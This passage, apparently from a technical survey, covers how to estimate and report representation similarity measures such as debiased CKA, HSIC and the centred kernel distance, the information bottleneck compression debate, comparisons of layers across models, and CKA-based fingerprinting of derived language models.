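The first term in the brackets sums the products of matching off-diagonal entries. The other two terms do the centring, with counts adjusted for the missing diagonal. Replacing all three HSIC terms in the CKA formula with HSIC₀ gives *debiased* CKA. For unrelated layers it is around zero, so it is negative about half of the time.

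Debiased estimates are still noisy. If we treat the four inputs of the example as a sample, debiased linear CKA with the label is 0.97 for B and −0.59 for C, compared with 0.8 and 0 without debiasing. The original values are exact when these four inputs are the whole population. With so few inputs, neither version is a reliable estimate for a larger population.

Murphy and colleagues tested ordinary and debiased CKA on brain recordings, where small samples are common. They compared two image classifiers with fMRI responses to 720 images and with MEG responses (magnetic recordings from outside the skull) to 1,854 images. As a control, they shuffled the recordings so that each image was paired with the response to another. Ordinary CKA rose through the layers of both networks for real and shuffled recordings alike, and for MEG the shuffled scores were as high as the real ones. Debiased CKA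 was zero for the shuffled recordings and slightly positive for the real fMRI data. It showed no alignment for the real MEG data, so the high ordinary scores there had nothing to do with the images.

Reducing the noise requires more inputs. In *The Minimax Rate of HSIC Estimation*, Szabó (2024) presents a proof, joint with Florian Kalinke, that no estimator's worst-case error can shrink faster than 1/√n. (Their HSIC is the square root of the one used here.) The standard estimators reach this rate, so halving the error takes four times as many inputs.

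CKA can be estimated on more samples than fit in memory at once. Nguyen and colleagues compute HSIC₀ on batches of 256 images, average CKA's numerator and the two parts of its denominator separately over many batches, and then divide. The result converges to the same value for any batch size, unlike an average of ordinary CKA scores from small batches.

### Sampled units

In brain recordings, the neurons are also a sample, which causes a bias in the opposite direction. *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) showed that debiased CKA does not correct this bias. It comes from the denominator, where HSIC(K,K) adds up the squared covariances between all pairs of neurons in one recording, including each neuron with itself. The numerator compares neurons from different recordings, so it contains no pairs of a neuron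 with itself.

Suppose we record two different sets of N neurons from the same large population. Each neuron has unit variance, and the squared correlation between two different neurons averages 0.01. The numerator of CKA is then 0.01 on average, while each HSIC in the denominator is 0.01 + 0.99/N. CKA is about 0.50 with 100 neurons per recording and 0.91 with 1,000, although the correct value is 1 because both recordings come from the same population.

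Chun and colleagues correct this by leaving out the terms that pair a neuron with itself. In recordings from three areas of the visual system, they found that conventional estimates had understated the similarity, especially for high-dimensional representations. The correction is relevant to artificial networks if the researcher measures only some of a layer's units. It is unnecessary if the question is about that particular layer and every unit is available, because the units are then not a sample.

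Even with both corrections, CKA is still biased, because it is a ratio and the average of a ratio is generally not the ratio of the averages. Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Centered Kernel Distance*, prove that no unbiased estimator of CKA exists. They study a related quantity that does have one, the squared centred kernel distance:

CKD² = HSIC(K,K) + HSIC(L,L) − 2·HSIC(K,L)

It uses linear kernels divided by the number of units, and it is zero when the two centred kernels are the same. Since it only adds and subtracts, unbiased estimates of the three parts give an unbiased total. With M inputs and N₁ and N₂ neurons in the two systems, the variance of the estimate is at most a constant times

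CKD²·ε + ε², where ε = 1/M + 1/N₁ + 1/N₂

The typical error in CKD² therefore shrinks in proportion to √ε when the two systems differ, and in proportion to ε when they are nearly the same. The rate does not depend on the dimension of the input space, so it is the same for natural images as for simple patterns. Xiong and colleagues found the predicted behaviour in random networks, trained image classifiers and recordings from monkeys.

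With 100 neurons per system and 1,000 inputs, the formula gives an ε of 0.021. Using ten times as many inputs would lower ε only to 0.0201, while doubling the number of neurons would lower it to 0.011. Xiong and colleagues advise keeping the numbers of inputs and neurons about equal, unless one is much easier to increase.

Unlike CKA, CKD is not normalised, so it changes when one system's activations double in size. Xiong and colleagues say that they consider CKD easier to analyse than other measures, but not better.

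### A procedure for reporting a score

A good start is to sweep the bandwidth over seven values, doubling from 0.1 to 6.4 times the median distance. This covers most of the range between the two limits, and for CKA the linear kernel can stand in for the upper limit. The average off-diagonal similarity shows where the limits begin, since the Gram matrix is almost the identity when this average is near 0 and almost constant when it is near 1. If the order of the layers stays the same between the limits, it probably doesn't depend on the bandwidth. If the order changes, the researcher should state the distances at which the result holds. The researcher should also choose a main bandwidth before seeing the scores.

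The next step is to find the score that unrelated data would get. Shuffling the inputs of one representation breaks the pairing but leaves everything else about both representations unchanged, including their widths and outliers. Shuffling only reorders the rows and columns of a Gram matrix, so repeating it many times takes little compute. With 999 shuffles, a score higher than all the shuffled scores has a p-value of 0.001. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) used such a baseline to show that wider and deeper networks get higher raw scores, which weakens some claims that large models converge.

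If the reported score is the highest among many pairs of layers, the baseline has to be the highest score among the same number of unrelated pairs. Two models with 24 layers each have 576 pairs, and the best of 576 unrelated pairs can score high by chance. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) applies each shuffle to all layers of a model at once and then takes the highest score again. It sets scores below a high quantile of these maxima to zero and rescales the rest so that a perfect score is still 1. Xiong and colleagues object that this kind of calibration gives a better zero point but does not correct the bias from sampling inputs or neurons. Using the calibration together with the debiased estimator therefore makes sense.

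Shuffling cannot show whether training produced the similarity. Two untrained networks given the same images can score far above the shuffled baseline, because random layers tend to keep similar images similar. Measuring untrained networks with the same architecture shows how much of the similarity comes from the data and the architecture alone. Kornblith and colleagues compared untrained networks with networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. The early layers of the two trained groups were similar to each other and much less similar to those of the untrained networks.

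An error bar requires resampling the inputs, and also the units if they are a sample. Xiong and colleagues recommend bootstrapping both at once by drawing new datasets of the same size with replacement. They warn that the bootstrap is unreliable when the true distance is close to zero, where a permutation test works better. Drawing with replacement also repeats some inputs, which brings perfect matches back into the off-diagonal entries, so it helps to check the result on smaller subsets drawn without replacement.

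Along with the score, a reader needs the kernel's formula, the bandwidth as a multiple of the median distance, the number of inputs and units, the estimator, both baselines and the error bar. *MIRCID* (2026), a study of models for drug research, reports much of this for its CKA scores. It gives the formulas for its linear and Gaussian kernels, sets a separate median bandwidth for each representation from the training data, computes debiased scores on held-out data, and notes that these scores can be negative.

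## Tracking input and label information through layers during training

An information plane plots each layer of a network as a point. The horizontal axis shows the layer's estimated mutual information with the input, I(X;T), and the vertical axis shows the same estimate for the label, I(T;Y). To follow training, researchers save the network's weights at intervals, run the same inputs through every saved copy and estimate both quantities, so that each layer traces a path. They call upward movement fitting and leftward movement compression.

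The true I(X;T) of a deterministic network is infinite or constant, so its estimate can change during training only because of the researcher's choice of bins, noise or kernel. In 2017, two researchers nevertheless interpreted this change as a loss of information about the input, and proposed that it explains why deep networks generalise. Later experiments support a much narrower interpretation.

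### The 2017 experiment

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby trained small networks on an artificial task. Each input was 12 binary digits representing 12 points spread evenly over a sphere, giving 4,096 possible inputs. The label was a yes-or-no property of the pattern that did not change when the sphere rotated, with a little noise that left I(X;Y) at about 0.99 bits. The hidden layers had 12, 10, 7, 5, 4, 3 and 2 tanh units. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby trained 50 copies of the network with different random starting weights, each on a different random 85% of the inputs.

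To measure a layer, they divided each unit's range, from −1 to 1, into 30 equal bins and ran all 4,096 inputs through the network. The results had no sampling error because these inputs were the whole population and the label probabilities were known.

The layers gained information about the label during the first few hundred epochs (passes through the training data), then lost information about the input over the next several thousand. The 50 copies followed very similar paths.

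Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby attributed the fall in I(X;T) to the randomness of stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each weight update from a small random batch of examples. Early in training, most batches gave updates in similar directions. After about 350 epochs, the differences between the batches' updates were much larger than the average update, so the weights moved almost at random, like a diffusing particle. They argued that this movement spreads the weights as widely as a low training error allows, and therefore maximises H(X|T), the uncertainty about the input that remains when the layer is known. Since H(X) does not change, I(X;T) has to fall.

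They used the same argument to explain why having many layers helps. If diffusion needs a time of about eᵏ to remove k nats, then removing 4 nats in one layer takes about 55 units of time, but removing 1 nat in each of four layers takes about 11. In their experiments, a network with one hidden layer had not learned the label well after 10,000 epochs, while a network with six had all the label information at its output within 400.

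They believed that compression was largely responsible for the absence of overfitting in deep learning, but their results with little data fit this belief less well. When they trained on only 5% of the inputs, the layers lost label information during the compression phase. They attributed most of the overfitting to this phase. They said their findings should be checked on larger problems but, if general, could explain "the phenomenal success of Deep Learning".

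### Saturating units

Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, reran the experiment with the original code and got the same two phases. When they replaced tanh with ReLU, the input score rose throughout training in every ReLU layer, and only the last layer, which had sigmoid units, compressed. They found the same difference between tanh and ReLU in larger networks trained on MNIST, where they estimated the score from pairwise distances and assumed noise instead of bins.

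A single unit is enough to show why. It multiplies a standard normal input by a weight w and applies its activation function. The table gives the information about the input that remains after binning, using bins as wide as those in the 2017 experiment, with no upper limit on the ReLU bins.

| Weight w | tanh unit (bits) | ReLU unit (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.6 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 4.9 | 3.3 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 5.1 |
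| 100 | 1.2 | 6.8 |

With a small weight, the tanh unit's activations occupy only a few bins near zero. At w = 1 they fill all 30 bins almost evenly. At w = 100 the unit is saturated. Nearly every activation is close to −1 or 1, so the binned value has an entropy of little more than one bit. The ReLU unit also maps half of its inputs to a single value, but the other half spread over more bins as w grows. Weights usually grow during training, so a tanh unit moves down its column of the table, and its entropy rises at first and then falls, which appears as compression.

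Layers could also compress in ways that a single unit cannot, for instance by ignoring some directions in the input. Saxe and colleagues looked for this in linear networks, whose units have no activation function, and found no compression. With Gaussian inputs and added Gaussian noise, they could compute the mutual information exactly by summing the earlier formula for a single noisy unit over the perpendicular directions of the layer's activations.

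They then gave a linear network 30 inputs that mattered for the task and 70 that were pure noise. Information about the 70 irrelevant inputs rose and then fell, while total information about the input did not fall. The network discarded irrelevant detail while it learned the relevant part, rather than in a separate phase. A plot of total information would not have shown this.

To test the role of randomness, they trained networks on the full dataset at every step, which removes the differences between batches. The tanh networks compressed about as much as with SGD, and the ReLU networks still did not compress. The transition from consistent to noisy gradients also occurred in networks that never compressed. They also found a gap in the theoretical argument. Random updates may spread out the weights that different training runs could reach, but H(X|T) measures uncertainty about the input for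 a single fixed set of weights. There is no general reason why maximising the spread of weights should maximise H(X|T).

The original authors replied that the critics had estimated the mutual information incorrectly. This objection could affect the ReLU results, which depend on the choice of bins or noise. It does not affect the linear networks, where the calculation is exact once the noise is given, or the full-batch experiment, which used the same kind of measurement as the original. Shwartz-Ziv's 2022 dissertation, *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, includes a 2019 manuscript with Amichai Painsky and Tishby on compression and generalisation. It lists both that manuscript and the 2017 paper as not yet published in a peer-reviewed venue.

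### Clusters of inputs from the same class

If the exact mutual information cannot change, some other property of the tanh networks must have changed. Goldfeld and colleagues identified that property by using their noisy networks, in which I(X;T) does depend on the weights.

Their simplest example is one noisy tanh unit with four equally likely inputs, −3, −1, 1 and 3, of which only 3 belongs to the second class. The weight starts at zero, so all four activations coincide and the mutual information is zero. As the weight grows, the activations separate and the information rises towards log₂ 4 = 2 bits. Then the activations for −3 and −1 both approach −1 and the noise makes them indistinguishable, which leaves 1.5 bits. When the activation for 1 joins them, 0.81 bits remain. The mutual information thus roughly tracks how many groups of inputs remain distinguishable despite the noise. With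 stronger noise, the three inputs of the first class are never distinguishable from one another, and the information only rises as the two classes move apart.

The full network behaved the same way. With tanh units and noise of standard deviation 0.005, information in the fifth hidden layer, which has three units, rose at first. Around epoch 80 the activations began to form clusters, mostly of inputs from the same class, and the information fell. Later, saturation pushed these clusters into opposite corners of the cube of possible activations, and the information fell further. When a penalty during training kept the weight matrices close to orthonormal, most units did not saturate, no tight clusters formed, and compression almost disappeared.

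Clusters can also form without saturation. A linear version of the network compressed because it projected the inputs onto fewer dimensions, where they formed several groups. Goldfeld and colleagues also constructed a two-unit leaky ReLU network that compresses. In the linear networks of Saxe and colleagues, the inputs varied equally in all directions, so groups were less likely to form. The activation function is therefore only one influence on whether clusters form.

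In the noisy networks, binned entropy rose and fell with the mutual information, although its values were different. Goldfeld and colleagues concluded that the earlier experiments on deterministic networks had been measuring clustering. They then checked a deterministic convolutional network on MNIST by comparing distances between images within the same class and across classes. The two sets of distances overlapped heavily in the pixels and in both convolutional layers, but separated after a single epoch in the two fully connected layers. The binned entropy of whole layers had revealed nothing in this network, but the binned entropy of individual units fell gradually for most units in the third layer.

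Same-class clustering is perhaps the most useful finding from the dispute, because it is a definite property of the activations that researchers can measure using distances, without estimating mutual information.

### Adaptive bins and other estimators

With fixed bins, a layer's score falls when its activations form tighter groups or when they all shrink. In 2019, Chelombiev, Houghton and O'Donnell tried to remove this effect of scale by adapting the bins and noise to the network. At every epoch, they placed each layer's bin boundaries at percentiles of its current activations, so that each bin held about the same number of values. For noise-based estimates, they set the noise in proportion to the layer's largest activation.

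According to Geiger's review of this literature, some ReLU networks showed compression, but ReLU networks did not compress on average. Depending on the random starting weights, the input score could rise and then fall, fall and then rise, only rise, or stay the same. Weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small, made ReLU networks compress. These results count equally against the claim that ReLU networks never compress and the claim that a two-phase pattern is universal. But the scores are hard to interpret because percentile bins are narrow where activations are dense, which partly cancels the clustering one might want to detect.

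The table shows how much results varied across the studies Geiger reviewed. The 4,096 patterns are the artificial inputs used in the 2017 experiment, LeNet-5 is a small convolutional network, VGG-16 is a much deeper one, and CINIC-10 is a collection of small photographs.

| Network and data | Estimator | Did the input score fall? |
|---|---|---|
| Tanh, 4,096 patterns | 30 fixed bins | Yes |
| ReLU, 4,096 patterns | Fixed bins | No |
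| ReLU, 4,096 patterns | Adaptive bins | In some runs |
| Fully connected, MNIST | MINE with fixed noise | Only with weight decay |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | MINE without noise | Yes, from the first epoch |
| ResNet, CINIC-10 | Image generator | Yes, near the end |
| LeNet-5 with sigmoid units, MNIST | Matrix-based, one kernel per map | No |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | Matrix-based, one kernel per layer | In deeper layers |

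Geiger argues that these results do not really contradict each other, because information planes made with different estimators show different quantities, even if their axes have the same names. He gives a geometric explanation for estimators that use bins, fixed noise or kernels, whose scores fall when a layer maps its inputs to a few dense clusters or to a small region. Clustering by class can also explain fitting, since inputs in separate clusters are easy to assign to the right label even with coarse bins.

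This reading also explains the order of the layers in many plots. In the 2017 network, deeper layers had lower input scores, but they were also narrower, which leaves fewer combinations of bins. The order matches the data processing inequality, but that inequality does not apply to layers that are binned separately. Schiemer and Ye trained a network with a layer of 2 units followed by one of 12. The wider layer had the higher score throughout training, although it received all its information from the narrower one.

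The geometric explanation does not cover every result in the table. Darlow and Storkey trained a model to reconstruct images from a layer's activations and scored how well it did. A fall in that score means the images became harder for the model to recover, which can happen without tighter clusters. Jónsson, Cherubini and Eleftheriou used MINE on VGG-16, and their final estimates for one layer showed less information about the input than about the label. The data processing inequality rules this out for the true values, so at least one of the estimates was wrong.

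### Compression and generalisation

Saxe and colleagues found that networks could generalise well or overfit, with or without compression. The original tanh network compressed and generalised well. The same kind of network compressed but overfitted when trained on 30% of the data. Of the networks that did not compress, the ReLU networks and one linear network generalised well, while another linear network overfitted badly.

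The results from the noisy networks also do not favour compression. In the tanh network that compressed, the test loss began to rise around epoch 3,200, while two layers were still compressing. The version with the weight penalty did not compress. Its test loss did not rise, and its test accuracy was slightly higher, at 98% instead of 97%.

Geiger adds that convolutional layers often keep nearly all their inputs distinct throughout training, and that networks built to be invertible can classify well. Good performance therefore doesn't require compression in the hidden layers. He finds the evidence against a causal link between compression and performance more convincing than the evidence for one, although he finds it plausible that clustering *by class* might be sufficient for good performance.

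The best evidence for a link comes from the final softmax layer, which outputs a probability for each class. *Utilizing Information Bottleneck to Evaluate the Capability of Deep Neural Networks* reports that validation accuracy was higher when this layer had low input information and high label information. When two networks had the same label information, the one with less input information was often more accurate. This is plausible for softmax outputs because a confident network gives almost all the probability to one class, so its outputs fall into few combinations of bins. Measured input information therefore partly reflects confidence, and the result is only weak evidence about hidden layers. The second phase was also absent in some shallow networks on harder data.

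*How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?* (2023) proves that controlling the information bottleneck is one way to control generalisation error. This result gives a reason to try training methods that limit information, but it does not imply that ordinary training limits information or that networks must limit it to generalise well.

### Kernel scores in larger networks

Binning whole layers does not work for wide networks, so researchers turned to kernels. Yu and colleagues applied matrix-based entropy to LeNet-5 with sigmoid units, which saturate at both ends, as tanh units do. Geiger reports that the input and label scores both rose quickly and neither fell, either on MNIST or on Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing images. Saturating units therefore do not guarantee a fall under every estimator. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) notes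 that matrix-based entropy did not scale to networks as wide as VGG or ResNet.

Wickstrøm and colleagues could take measurements on VGG-16 because they used a single kernel for each layer. They found compression in its deeper layers and in small fully connected networks trained on MNIST, with both tanh and ReLU units. In a smaller convolutional network, they found compression only in the softmax layer.

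A kernel can produce such a fall through clustering alone. Suppose a batch contains 100 images, ten from each class, and every pair has a similarity of zero. The matrix-based entropy is then log₂ 100 = 6.6 bits. If images within each class become identical under the kernel, while images from different classes keep a similarity of zero, the entropy falls to log₂ 10 = 3.3 bits. The rule used to choose the bandwidth favors values that produce this block pattern in the Gram matrix, so part of the measured fall may come from the rule. In the softmax layer, the input score was lower than the label score, which Geiger attributes to using different bandwidths for the two.

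HSIC can be used to compare different ways of training the same network. End-to-end training adjusts every layer using the error at the output, while layer-wise training gives each layer its own local error and no signal from later layers. Sakamoto and Sato compared the two with normalised HSIC. They concluded that end-to-end training makes the layers take on different roles, and that this leads to an information bottleneck in the final representation. Their scores measure how strongly a layer depends on the input under particular kernels, not the mutual information between them. The comparison is still sensible if differences in the scale of the activations do not affect the scores, because the architecture and measurement choices can be the same for both methods.

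*Information-Theoretic Greedy Layer-wise Training for Traffic Sign Recognition* (2025) tracked VGG-16 and a ten-layer ResNet through 1,000 epochs of end-to-end training on CIFAR-10, plotting each layer's information about the previous layer rather than about the input. The entropy of the layers rose and then fell, and the earlier layers settled first. The paper uses these results to argue for training the layers one after another, with an explicit compression term in each layer's objective. The order in which the layers settled is a reasonable motivation for this method, but the fall in entropy is a weaker one because it may accompany successful training without causing it.

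### VGG and ResNet in 2026

In *Uncovering Neural Learning Dynamics Through Latent Mutual Information*, Issitt, Merino and colleagues (2026) measured mutual information in three standard image classifiers, VGG-16, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, using Imagenette2, a small ten-class subset of the ImageNet photographs. They averaged each channel's activations over all positions in the image, then estimated mutual information from histograms with 20 bins, using the same settings for every layer and epoch. They interpret the results only as comparisons within a network.

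In trained VGG-16 and ResNet-18 networks, the label score rose clearly with depth and the input score fell. In untrained ones, the label score was low and the input score high at every depth, so the pattern came from training and not from the architecture or the histogram alone.

The change during training was much less regular. For the last third of the layers, Issitt and colleagues compared the input score at the start of training with the score when validation accuracy was highest. They tested all three architectures with ReLU and with tanh units, using three random starts each. The input score mostly rose with ReLU, while with tanh it rose in some runs and fell in others, and the more accurate networks did not compress more. Issitt and colleagues also looked for a late compression phase by measuring the slope of the input score after the label score had levelled off, but the slopes were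 close to zero.

These results agree with the earlier doubts about compression and extend them to networks used in practice. However, the measurement is coarse because averaging over positions discards where in the image a feature occurs. The methods section also doesn't explain how a layer with hundreds of channels, or a whole image, becomes one of the two variables in each histogram. The input score in particular may be a poor measure of how much of the image a layer retains.

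They also added the HSIC between each convolutional layer and the labels to the training objective, to reward dependence on the labels directly. VGG-16 reached 86.4% validation accuracy with this term and 79.4% without it, and each epoch took 5% to 7% longer. They describe the gain for ResNet-18 as tiny. Training layers to separate the classes can evidently help, but the size of the gain seems to depend on the architecture.

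*A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (2025) addresses the missing compression by changing the definition. It finds compression only for tanh with the standard measure, but for every activation function tested with its own measure. The new measure is defined on the inputs and gives one path per training run instead of one per layer. The paper also reports consistent dynamics for ResNets on CIFAR-10 and for BERT, a language model, during fine-tuning. The new measure may describe learning better, but these results do not re-establish the 2017 claim, which was about a different quantity.

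### Which findings survive a change of estimator

The most direct check is to apply several estimators to the same networks, as *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026) did for label information in 75 trained ReLU networks on three datasets. One estimator groups inputs by the route they take through the network's ReLU units and ignores differences within a group. Its estimate rose with depth on all three datasets, and estimates from binning and k-means clustering followed it closely. On fully connected MNIST networks, however, the nearest-neighbour estimator KSG stayed between 2.7 and 2.8 bits in all three layers, while the route-based estimate rose from about 0.95 to 2.0 bits. On one of the other datasets, the KSG estimate fell slightly with depth, from about 2.6 to 2.4 bits.

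True label information cannot rise with depth in such networks, so the KSG pattern is more plausible for mutual information. The other estimators measure how much of the label can be read from a coarse description of the layer. In the earlier example of a layer that turns representation C into A, using one bin for positive values and one for negative values makes the estimated label information rise from 0 bits to 1 bit, although the true value is 1 bit for both. The rise with depth in VGG-16 and ResNet-18 probably has the same cause. Later layers put the class into a form that survives averaging and binning, which is useful, but they do not add information about it.

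Fitting during training is a more robust finding. Geiger found that most studies reported a rise in the label score, whatever the estimator, although in some convolutional networks it was already high at the start. There is also good evidence that same-class clusters form in later layers, since they appear in noisy mutual information, binned entropy and plain distances between activations. Tight clusters do not always form, however, and the network with the weight penalty classified well without them.

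The evidence does not support a general compression phase. Whether the input score falls depends on the activation function, the weight penalty, the random initialization and the estimator, and sometimes all four matter within the same small network. The mutual information between the input and the predicted class is finite and easy to estimate because the class takes only a few values. Balda, Behboodi and Mathar measured it in several architectures and saw no compression. The mutual information rose before the predictions began to match the labels.

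## Comparing the representations of different models

Copies of a network saved during training share the same units, so researchers can follow a layer from one copy to the next. The units of two separately trained networks don't correspond in this way, and the networks may also differ in width and depth. Researchers therefore compare how each network arranges the same set of inputs.

### Building a similarity map

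Researchers run the same n inputs through both models, in the same order, and record the activations at every layer. For an image classifier, each layer gives one vector per image. A language model gives one vector per token (a word or part of a word), and two models may split the same text into different tokens, so their vectors may not correspond one to one. Researchers therefore usually reduce each text to a single vector per layer. *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (Potter, Eisape and colleagues, 2026) uses the vector of the last token, which in most current language models is the only one that can depend on the whole text. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (Wu and Khosla, 2026) averages the vectors of all the tokens.

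Researchers then build a Gram matrix for each layer and compute CKA for every pair of layers, with one layer from each model. If the models have 24 and 32 layers, this gives 768 scores, which they usually show as a heatmap. A bright diagonal means that layers at similar depths have similar representations.

Potter and colleagues describe two ways to reduce this map to a single number. The first method averages all the scores. A model compared with itself then scores below 1, because its early layers differ from its late ones. The language model Phi-4, for example, scores 0.92. The second method matches each layer to the most similar layer in the other model and averages the scores of these matches in both directions, so identical models score 1. For the 4-billion and 12-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 3, the plain average is 0.11 and the best-match average is 0.29. As noted earlier, the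 baseline for a best-match average has to include the same search.

The measured similarity between models also depends on the inputs. Potter and colleagues computed their scores on encyclopedia text, two sets of mathematics problems and a set of questions about common misconceptions. The scores from the encyclopedia text and from one of the mathematics sets agreed relatively poorly on which models were similar.

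### Mutual information and nearest neighbours

Mutual information is a poor way to compare models. On a finite dataset, it has the same constant value between two networks as between a layer and the input, so it doesn't show how similar the networks are. If each network keeps 10,000 images distinct, the value is 13.3 bits, even if one network has random weights. Kornblith and colleagues concluded that mutual information is not useful for this purpose, and added that in a fully invertible network it equals the entropy of the input for any two layers. Adding noise or bins would again make the result depend on the researcher's choices for both models.

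Like CKA, nearest-neighbour overlap, the other common choice, depends on how a layer arranges its inputs. It is the share of an input's k nearest neighbours that two models have in common, averaged over all inputs. With k = 10 and 1,000 inputs, two unrelated models would score about 0.01. The score depends on the number of inputs, because adding more brings the ten nearest neighbours closer together, so a high score then requires the models to match on finer distinctions. Doshi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Platonic Representations in Language Models*, mostly use a related measure called information imbalance. It is based on how each input's nearest neighbour in one model ranks among that input's neighbours in the other, and is 0 for perfect agreement and 1 for unrelated models.

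Two representations can be similar by a local measure but different by a global one, or the reverse. Wu and Khosla showed this with a simulation of 20 points in five groups. As the global measure they used representational similarity analysis (RSA), the rank correlation between two models' distances over all pairs of inputs. Rearranging the groups while keeping the distances within each one gave a correlation of 1.00 among close neighbours but only 0.14 overall. Shuffling the points within each group while keeping the groups in place gave −0.16 among close neighbours and 0.93 overall.

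### Matching layers across random starts

CKA became popular largely because of the 2019 test described earlier, in which Kornblith and colleagues matched the layers of identical networks trained from different random starts. Linear CKA found the right layer 99.3% of the time, while most older methods did little better than the 10% or so expected from guessing.

| Measure | Layers matched correctly |
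|---|---|
| CCA, mean correlation | 1.4% |
| CCA, mean squared correlation | 10.6% |
| Projection-weighted CCA | 11.1% |
| SVCCA, better of two versions | 15.1% |
| Linear HSIC | 22.2% |
| Linear regression | 45.4% |
| Linear CKA | 99.3% |

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds a weighted sum of the units in each of two layers so that the two sums correlate as strongly as possible. It then finds further pairs of sums that are uncorrelated with the earlier ones. CCA counts a direction with almost no variance as much as one with a lot. SVCCA first drops the directions with the least variance, and projection-weighted CCA gives less weight to directions that explain little of the activations. Kornblith and colleagues show that linear CKA makes essentially the same comparison as CCA but weights every direction by its variance in both layers. Linear HSIC uses the same weighting but doesn't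 normalise for the scale of the activations, so a layer with large activations can have the highest score whatever it represents.

The test assumes that layers in the same position should be the most similar. This is reasonable for identical architectures, but passing the test shows only that a measure ranks layers correctly. CCA's failure was also partly specific to these networks, since all the measures did clearly better than chance on transformers, the architecture behind today's language models.

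### Wider and deeper networks

Kornblith and colleagues also used CKA to study the effect of adding layers to a network. They repeated the layers of a convolutional network two, four or eight times. Doubling the depth improved accuracy, but increasing it further reduced accuracy. In the deepest network, more than half of the layers were very similar to the last one. To check whether these layers contributed little, they trained a linear classifier on each layer, and found that accuracy stopped improving from layer to layer before the middle of the network.

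Wider networks had more similar representations. CKA approached 1 as width increased, and it did so at smaller widths in early layers than in later ones. Some of this increase may come from the estimator, since ordinary CKA also rises with width for unrelated layers. Kornblith and colleagues used 10,000 test images, which limits this bias but may not remove it in convolutional layers with tens of thousands of units.

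In *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?*, Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2020) compared residual networks of many widths and depths. They found the large blocks of similar layers that they later traced to a few dominant images. The blocks appeared when a network was large relative to its training set, and smaller networks developed them when trained on less data. Linear classifiers trained on successive layers inside a block improved little, and removing some of those layers barely affected the network's accuracy.

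Wide and deep networks had similar representations at about the same proportional depth, except inside the blocks, where even networks that differed only in their random initialization were highly dissimilar. This dissimilarity is probably weak evidence of how the networks represent most images, because the images that dominate a block can change from one training run to the next.

Networks with similar representations still made different mistakes. Nguyen and colleagues trained 100 deep and 100 wide networks whose average accuracy on CIFAR-10 was statistically indistinguishable. The two groups' accuracy on individual images differed by much more than chance would explain. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, accuracy differed significantly in 419 classes, compared with about 50 expected by chance. The differences were small, with wide networks 0.3 percentage points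 more accurate on structures and landscapes and deep ones 0.3 points more accurate on consumer goods.

### Similarity scores and what networks do

In 2021, Frances Ding, Jean-Stanislas Denain and Jacob Steinhardt proposed a stricter test of similarity measures than matching layers. They argued that a measure should be sensitive to changes that affect a network's behaviour but not to other changes. They varied the random initialization and deleted directions of variance from the activations, then compared the scores with differences in behaviour, such as the accuracy of probes or accuracy on unfamiliar data. CCA and CKA each had weaknesses. An older method, which rotates one representation to fit the other and measures the remaining distance, did surprisingly well, but in some settings every measure failed.

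The two-unit layer from the section on kernel measures shows why CKA can miss an important change. One unit equals the label (1, 1, −1, −1), and the other is ten times as large and unrelated to the label. Deleting the label unit makes classification impossible, but linear CKA between the original and reduced layers is still 0.99995 because the other unit accounts for nearly all the variance.

Conversely, MohammadReza Davari and colleagues showed in 2022 that one can often change CKA greatly with little effect on a network's behaviour, for example by moving the activations for some inputs without crossing the boundary between classes. The simplest case is adding a unit that has no effect on the next layer. Suppose a layer consists only of the label unit, and we add a unit with values 3, −3, 3, −3 and give it a weight of zero in the next layer. The network's outputs stay the same, but CKA between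 the old and new versions of the layer is 0.11.

Adding the ignored unit can also raise CKA. If one network has only the label unit and another has only a unit with values 1, −1, −1, 1, their CKA is 0. Adding the ignored unit to both networks raises their CKA to 0.99 without changing either network's outputs.

The dominant images in wide and deep networks had a similar effect on CKA and arose in ordinary training, so CKA can't be defended on the grounds that nobody trains networks with such units on purpose. A better defence is Kornblith and colleagues' argument that large directions of variance matter because they affect how networks learn. This argument supports using CKA to compare the arrangement of inputs in two layers, but not to infer that two networks behave alike. Lukas Braun, Erin Grant and Andrew Saxe proved in 2025 that, in deep linear networks, similarity of representation can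 be completely independent of similarity of function.

A high similarity score that is well above the scores for shuffled inputs and untrained networks shows that the largest differences between inputs are much the same in both layers, but not that the networks compute the same thing. A low score shows that the largest differences are not the same, but one layer may still contain all the information in the other. To check this, a researcher can fit a linear map from one layer to the other and test it on new inputs.

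### Identifying copied models

One use of CKA is model fingerprinting, which tests whether a suspect model descends from another. Developers sometimes fine-tune someone else's language model, or train it further on their own data, and present the result as their own work. For many public models, records show whether one descends from the other, so the CKA result can be checked.

In *REEF*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) used linear CKA to compare Llama-2-7B with models derived from it and with unrelated models, on 200 questions and answers from TruthfulQA, a set about common misconceptions. The average score was 0.96 for derived models and 0.24 for unrelated ones. Models with the same architecture but different training data also had low scores, so a shared architecture alone does not explain the high scores.

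CKA scores stayed high after most changes to a model. Llemma-7B, which is Llama-2-7B trained on about 700 billion more tokens, still scored 0.996. Comparing weights directly failed after much less training, giving a similarity of only 0.03 for a model fine-tuned on 1.8 billion tokens. CKA also stayed high when pruning removed 90% of a model's parameters.

The results for merged models are less clear. One model combined knowledge from three others, and its CKA was nearly 1 with Llama-2-7B but only 0.67 and 0.62 with the other two. Zhang and colleagues count all three as identified. The three scores reported for another merged model match those for three pruned models to four decimal places, which looks like a copying error.

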